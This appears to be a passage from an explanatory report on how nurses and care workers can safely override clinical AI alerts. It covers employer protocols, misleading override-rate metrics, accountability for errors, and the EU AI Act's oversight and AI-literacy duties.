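The last barrier is lack of feedback. A nurse who overrides an alert at the end of her shift may never learn whether the patient had sepsis, and someone who reports a problem with a tool and hears nothing back probably won't report another. It isn't clear how much each barrier matters relative to the others, because most of the evidence is nurses' own accounts.

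### What employers must provide

Staff need written authority to hold a step triggered by an AI output while they get a decision on it. Nursing leaders at the launch summit of NAIIC, a nursing and AI group, asked for clear protocols for when an AI output conflicts with the bedside assessment (proceedings published by Florida State University). One sentence in the sepsis protocol would have helped Hart: "If you think a step is unsafe for this patient, hold it and call the doctor now." The same rule should apply to care workers, with a phone number in place of "the doctor".

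Staff also need time to check alerts. In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients and 135 alerts, checking each alert for five minutes takes more than 11 hours. If the rota doesn't include those hours, staff have less time for medicine rounds and for helping patients wash and eat. In January 2026, 15,000 New York nurses went on strike for safer staffing and workplace protections, after their union argued that some large hospital systems were spending on AI while their units were short of staff. A hospital that relies on nurses to check its software should include that work when it decides how many nurses it needs.

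Two named contacts are better than one, because staff need somebody who can decide about the patient within minutes, including at night and at weekends, and somebody who can investigate the tool within days. The person responsible for the tool must have the power to switch it off. Otherwise, an AI scribe could stay in use even after staff have repeatedly reported that it invents allergies.

Staff most need protection from reprisal when they override an output and turn out to be wrong. Managers should judge them by what they could have known at the time and whether they told anyone about the override, not by how the patient fared. Punishing a careful nurse for overriding a correct alert would teach everyone on the ward to follow alerts even when they are wrong. This protection shouldn't cover a nurse who dismisses an alert without looking at the patient, because she hasn't used her judgement.

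Employers should involve staff before they buy a tool. Alqaisi and colleagues recommend that nurse managers involve nurses in procurement, set up escalation pathways and monitor safety events. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, told Scientific American that he staffed his team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first and believing the nurse if a nurse and a doctor disagree. That is good advice for judging how a tool will work on a ward, but a poor way to settle a disagreement about one patient's treatment.

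At Mount Sinai, a wound-care nurse had the idea for a tool that predicts bedsores, and she trains her colleagues to use it. The hospital's digital chief credits her for the high uptake, though uptake doesn't prove that the predictions are accurate. Nurses who doubt a prediction know they can ask her.

A union agreement can secure some of these things. The contract at UC Davis Health let nurses request a discussion before BioButton arrived, but it didn't guarantee them clear answers. A stronger clause would require the employer to state in writing how fast staff must respond to an alert, who may override it and what happens to staff who override it.

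### Why override rates mislead

Employers should review how staff respond to AI outputs, but the share of outputs they override is a poor measure of quality. Suppose two wards each get 100 alerts, of which 30 are correct.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts overridden, out of 70 | 58 | 10 |
| Right alerts overridden, out of 30 | 2 | 10 |
| All alerts overridden, out of 100 | 60 | 20 |

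Staff who made no mistakes would override 70 alerts, so ward A is close to ideal. Ward B's staff respond to 60 false alerts and dismiss a third of the true ones. A manager who saw only the last row might think ward A's staff were resisting technology and send them for training. A target for fewer overrides would make ward A's decisions more like ward B's.

The reviewer therefore has to read cases, including some in which staff followed the output, because those can reveal over-reliance. Reading 25 overrides and 25 followed alerts a month at ten minutes each takes about eight hours.

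The patient's outcome doesn't always show whether the alert or the nurse was right. If a nurse follows a sepsis alert and early antibiotics work, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and the alert will look false. If she overrides it but checks the patient every half hour and catches the infection in time, her override will look harmless, even though the alert was right.

Letting nurses choose from a short list of reasons makes the pattern more useful and takes them one click. The list could include "wrong reading", "already treated", "normal for this person" and "unsafe for this person". If 20 of ward A's 60 overrides were for patients already on treatment, the hospital could stop sending those alerts. If most overrides for a wrong reading involved patients with dark skin, somebody should check the sensor. The hospital should use the figures to correct the software and its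 protocols, and tell staff what it changed.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

Nursing bodies put responsibility for care on the nurse. *ANA Position Statement*, Stokes's account of the American Nurses Association's position on the ethical use of AI, quotes the association's 2015 code of ethics on nurses' accountability. The association's newer page, *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing. Nurses must shape what comes next*, says nurses "must remain the accountable decision-makers for patient care". Scotland's regulator of care staff takes the same view of care workers.

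The American Nurses Association (2026) met on 22 April 2026 with nursing leaders from practice, education, research, regulation, industry and policy, and published the findings in May. The main risks it lists include unclear accountability and liability, over-reliance, algorithmic bias, the mental load of badly introduced tools and the lack of nursing standards for judging them. It plans guardrails, a "playbook" for nurses, work on AI literacy, lobbying and collaboration with other sectors. The findings are the agreed views of experts after a single meeting and don't bind any employer.

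Pennic (2026) reports in *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* that the division of liability between nurse, institution and developer remains ambiguous, and that nurses' licences are at greater risk when care influenced by AI goes wrong. According to the report, nurses must be the final authority in all care decisions, and systems whose workings nobody can see are incompatible with professional accountability.

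Nurses do not have "final authority in all care decisions." Hart could refuse to give the fluids, but only the physician could order dopamine. The demand for transparent systems is also hard to meet because nobody can trace by hand how a complex model reaches its score. In experiments, explanations did little to help people catch errors. Hospitals can more easily tell nurses what a tool predicts, which data it uses and how often it is right on their ward, and this would probably be more useful to them.

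"Responsible" can also mean several things. A regulator can restrict a nurse's licence, an employer can discipline her, and a court can award damages, often against the employer. An unregistered care worker has no licence but can still lose her job. If a policy makes staff responsible for the AI outputs they use without specifying which consequences they could face, a frightened reader will assume all of them.

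### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on employers, which it calls deployers, and on suppliers, which it calls providers. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* rewrote Article 4 of the Act and postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Employers and suppliers take measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 (new wording: 27 July 2026) |
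| 14 | Suppliers of high-risk systems make human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Employers using high-risk systems give oversight to suitable people | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. A sepsis model that counts as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. An ordinary chatbot that gives general health information isn't usually high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 do little for a care worker who consults one.

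Article 4 is the only one of the three now in force, and it is weaker than it was. Employers must consider what their staff already know and the people they will use the system on, but they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of AI literacy. According to the preamble, a stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. A small care home might comply by holding a sensible team meeting, and a large hospital might comply by providing an online module, even if the module doesn't teach staff to spot a wrong score.

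Article 14 comes closest to a right to override. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. A score that nurses can't challenge would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

Under Article 26, the employer's central duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A nurse who must give the fluids no matter what she sees doesn't have that authority. The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that if using a system may put health and safety at risk, the employer must promptly inform the supplier, the distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. An employer can hardly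 do this unless staff reports reach someone who understands them.

These protections have large gaps. Software already on the market when Articles 14 and 26 take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers every copy of a model, including those sold later. A private hospital could therefore buy a sepsis tool in 2029 that meets neither article, as long as the supplier first sold it in 2027 and hasn't significantly changed the design. The European Commission may also limit the supplier's duties under Article 14 for products such as medical devices, if other EU law protects people at least equally well. It can't limit the employer's duties under Article 26 in this way.

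Employers may need the extra time. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations, even though breaking the rules on high-risk systems can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The guide came out a month before the amendments and gives August 2026 as the deadline, so hospitals using older guidance should check its dates. The Act does not protect nurses in Nevada or care workers in Oxford.

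### Is it fair to rely on staff as the safeguard?

Supporters of holding staff responsible for following AI outputs argue that nurses already have a similar duty with prescriptions. A nurse who gets a prescription for ten times the usual dose must question it, and "the doctor wrote it" is not a full excuse. Supporters see no reason to be more lenient when the error comes from software. They argue that if nobody at the bedside had to answer for following an output, people would check less, and the patient would have nobody in the room whose job was to object. The American Academy of Nursing makes the related point that AI needs human oversight to supply context and quality control.

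But a nurse can check a prescription more easily than a risk score, which weakens the comparison. She has learned the usual doses, can see the drug and the amount, and can phone the prescriber. With a risk score, she may not know what would be normal for this patient, can't see how the software calculated it, and has nobody to phone about it.

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says it is wrong to assume that operators overseeing an AI system have the authority to decide, that they have suitable means of overriding it, or that people and machines perform better together. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. In nursing, that context includes workload, which awareness of the bias doesn't reduce.

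Ziad Obermeyer, who helped expose racial bias in software that chose patients for extra care, points out that there is no single gatekeeper for AI as there is for drugs, and that hospitals often have to validate tools themselves. If a hospital hasn't done this, a nurse may unknowingly be the first person to test the tool on patients like theirs.

Both sides are partly right, because they tend to have different errors in mind. It is fair to expect a nurse to notice that a man's heels are red when his score is low, provided she has time to look and is allowed to act on what she sees. But only the employer and the supplier have the data to discover that a tool misses twice as many falls in one group of residents, or that an update last month made its alerts less accurate, so they should answer for those faults. The employer should also answer for a mistake that a nurse could see but had no time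 or permission to prevent.
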